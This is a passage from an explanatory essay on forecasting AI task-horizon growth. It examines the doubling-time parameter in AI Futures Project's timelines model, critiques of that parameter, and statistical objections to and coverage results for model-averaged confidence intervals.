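The 10% figure has large consequences. If the first doubling takes time T and each later one takes d times as long as the one before, infinitely many doublings take

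T + dT + d²T + … = T / (1 − d)

With T = 4.5 months and d = 0.9, the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, whatever its starting value. A critic writing as titotal pointed out that an AI model starting from a far shorter horizon would reach infinity on the same date. AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* answers that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling time, because the ease of a doubling depends on how capable the AI already is.

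The group's later model keeps d as an explicit parameter, with a median of 0.92, but applies it to effective compute instead of calendar time. If the first doubling took 4.5 months of calendar time, the horizon would become infinite after 30 months with d = 0.85, 56 months with d = 0.92 and 90 months with d = 0.95. With d = 1, growth is exponential and the horizon stays finite. The full model is about as sensitive to d. With its default settings, changing d from 0.92 to 1 moves its superintelligence date from July 2034 to after 2045.

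The data do little to constrain d, and AI Futures Project relies mainly on conceptual arguments. One, from METR, is that growth must eventually become faster than exponential for AI to reach an infinite horizon. AI Futures Project also argues that very long tasks draw on a common set of skills, such as planning and noticing mistakes, so progress on them should be more sudden. It now thinks a 45% weight on faster-than-exponential growth was too low.

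A physicist commenting on AI Futures Project's blog disputed the first argument, saying that a superhuman AI needs only a longer horizon than one person could achieve in a lifetime, which an exponential can reach. The argument from infinity also doesn't establish when the bend begins. Lifland tried to judge how hard successive doublings would be without looking at what his answers implied for the model. Comparing hours with weeks implied a d of about 0.93, and comparing weeks with years implied about 0.7. If these judgments are right, a constant d makes growth speed up too early and then not enough.

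### Objections to averaging

A common objection is that the true curve may not be on the list. None of Moss's four shapes has a sudden break, though METR's series seems to contain one. This is a problem for BIC and marginal-likelihood weights, which assume that one of the listed curves is true. As data accumulate, nearly all the weight goes to whichever curve is least wrong, and the interval shrinks around the date that curve predicts. Stacking does not assume that any curve is true, but it can still only combine the ones on the list. A forecaster can reserve some weight for a deliberately broad distribution of dates, though this requires one more judgment.

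Equal weighting double-counts near-duplicate curves. Equal weights on Moss's exponential, quadratic and power law give two-thirds of the total to curves that bend upward, only because two of them are on the list. The mean date for 125-year tasks is December 2030 with those weights, and May 2031 if the exponential gets half the weight and the others a quarter each. Duplicates can also make an average look more thorough than it is. Moss's example splits the weight equally between the quadratic and the power law. For the 50% horizon, their dates for 125-year tasks are six months apart, so the difference between curves supplies 6% of the variance, compared with 73% when the exponential and the quadratic are averaged instead. Weighting families of shapes first, and then dividing each family's weight among its members, avoids the double counting. Stacking also largely avoids it, because a second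 copy of a curve adds nothing to the combined prediction.

The most serious objection is that a curve's fit to past data is weak evidence about distant dates. In the ten-model example, the line and the quadratic differ by at most 0.65 doublings at the release dates, which is less than a typical residual, but by 3.8 doublings 17.5 months after the last release. The weights therefore depend on small differences between the curves, even though their forecasts are far apart. The AI Futures Project accepts this and gives conceptual arguments more weight than the fit. Moss writes of the choice between curves, "Your priors rule here." Weights from AIC are less objective than they look, because they assume that the curve that best described the last few years will also best describe the next few.

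The objection matters less for near thresholds. In the same example, the two curves reach the 30-hour threshold 4.3 months apart and the 167-hour threshold 8.2 months apart. Moss's exponential and quadratic dates are also further apart at longer thresholds, so a forecast for one-month tasks depends less on the weights than a forecast for 125-year tasks.

### Published coverage results

The weighted chances in the ten-model table follow the method in *Model-averaged Wald confidence intervals* (Turek and Fletcher, 2012). The older method computed one averaged estimate and put a symmetric interval around it. Turek and Fletcher instead average the models' tail areas, the probabilities beyond each end of the interval. In their simulations, the new intervals had consistently better coverage, often with little extra width. They also found that AIC weights gave better coverage than AICc or BIC weights.

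Later mathematical work reached more cautious conclusions. Kabaila, Welsh and Mainzer (2015), in *The Performance of the Turek-Fletcher Model Averaged Confidence Interval*, studied an average over two regressions, one of which has an extra term, as the quadratic does. Coverage is typically above 95% when the extra term's true value is zero, falls below 95% as the term grows, and returns to 95% once the term is large enough to detect clearly. The method does worst with a term that matters but is hard to detect, such as a modest bend in a ten-model trend. Kabaila and colleagues call the method "far from ideal" but find that it performs surprisingly well if the weights do not favor the simpler model too much.

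How much averaging can improve an interval depends on the correlation between the extra term and the quantity of interest. With a low correlation and a reasonable number of data points, no average can improve on the ordinary interval from the larger model. In the ten-model example, the correlation between the estimated curvature and the predicted log horizon at 17.5 months is 0.95, so some improvement is possible. But with such a high correlation, a forecast can also be badly wrong if it gives the curvature too little weight.

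Some averaged intervals perform worse. *Fletcher-Turek Model Averaged Profile Likelihood Confidence Intervals* examines a related method that averages likelihood-based intervals. In some situations its coverage was well below the stated level, and its intervals were longer than ordinary ones with the same minimum coverage.

All these results assume independent, normal errors and a true curve that is on the list, so they are best cases for AI trends. AICc is better than AIC at rejecting a bend that isn't there, but it does this by moving weight to the line, whose interval is too narrow if the bend is real. A forecaster who wants the date range to contain the true date as often as it should therefore has some reason to prefer AIC weights, even with ten models.
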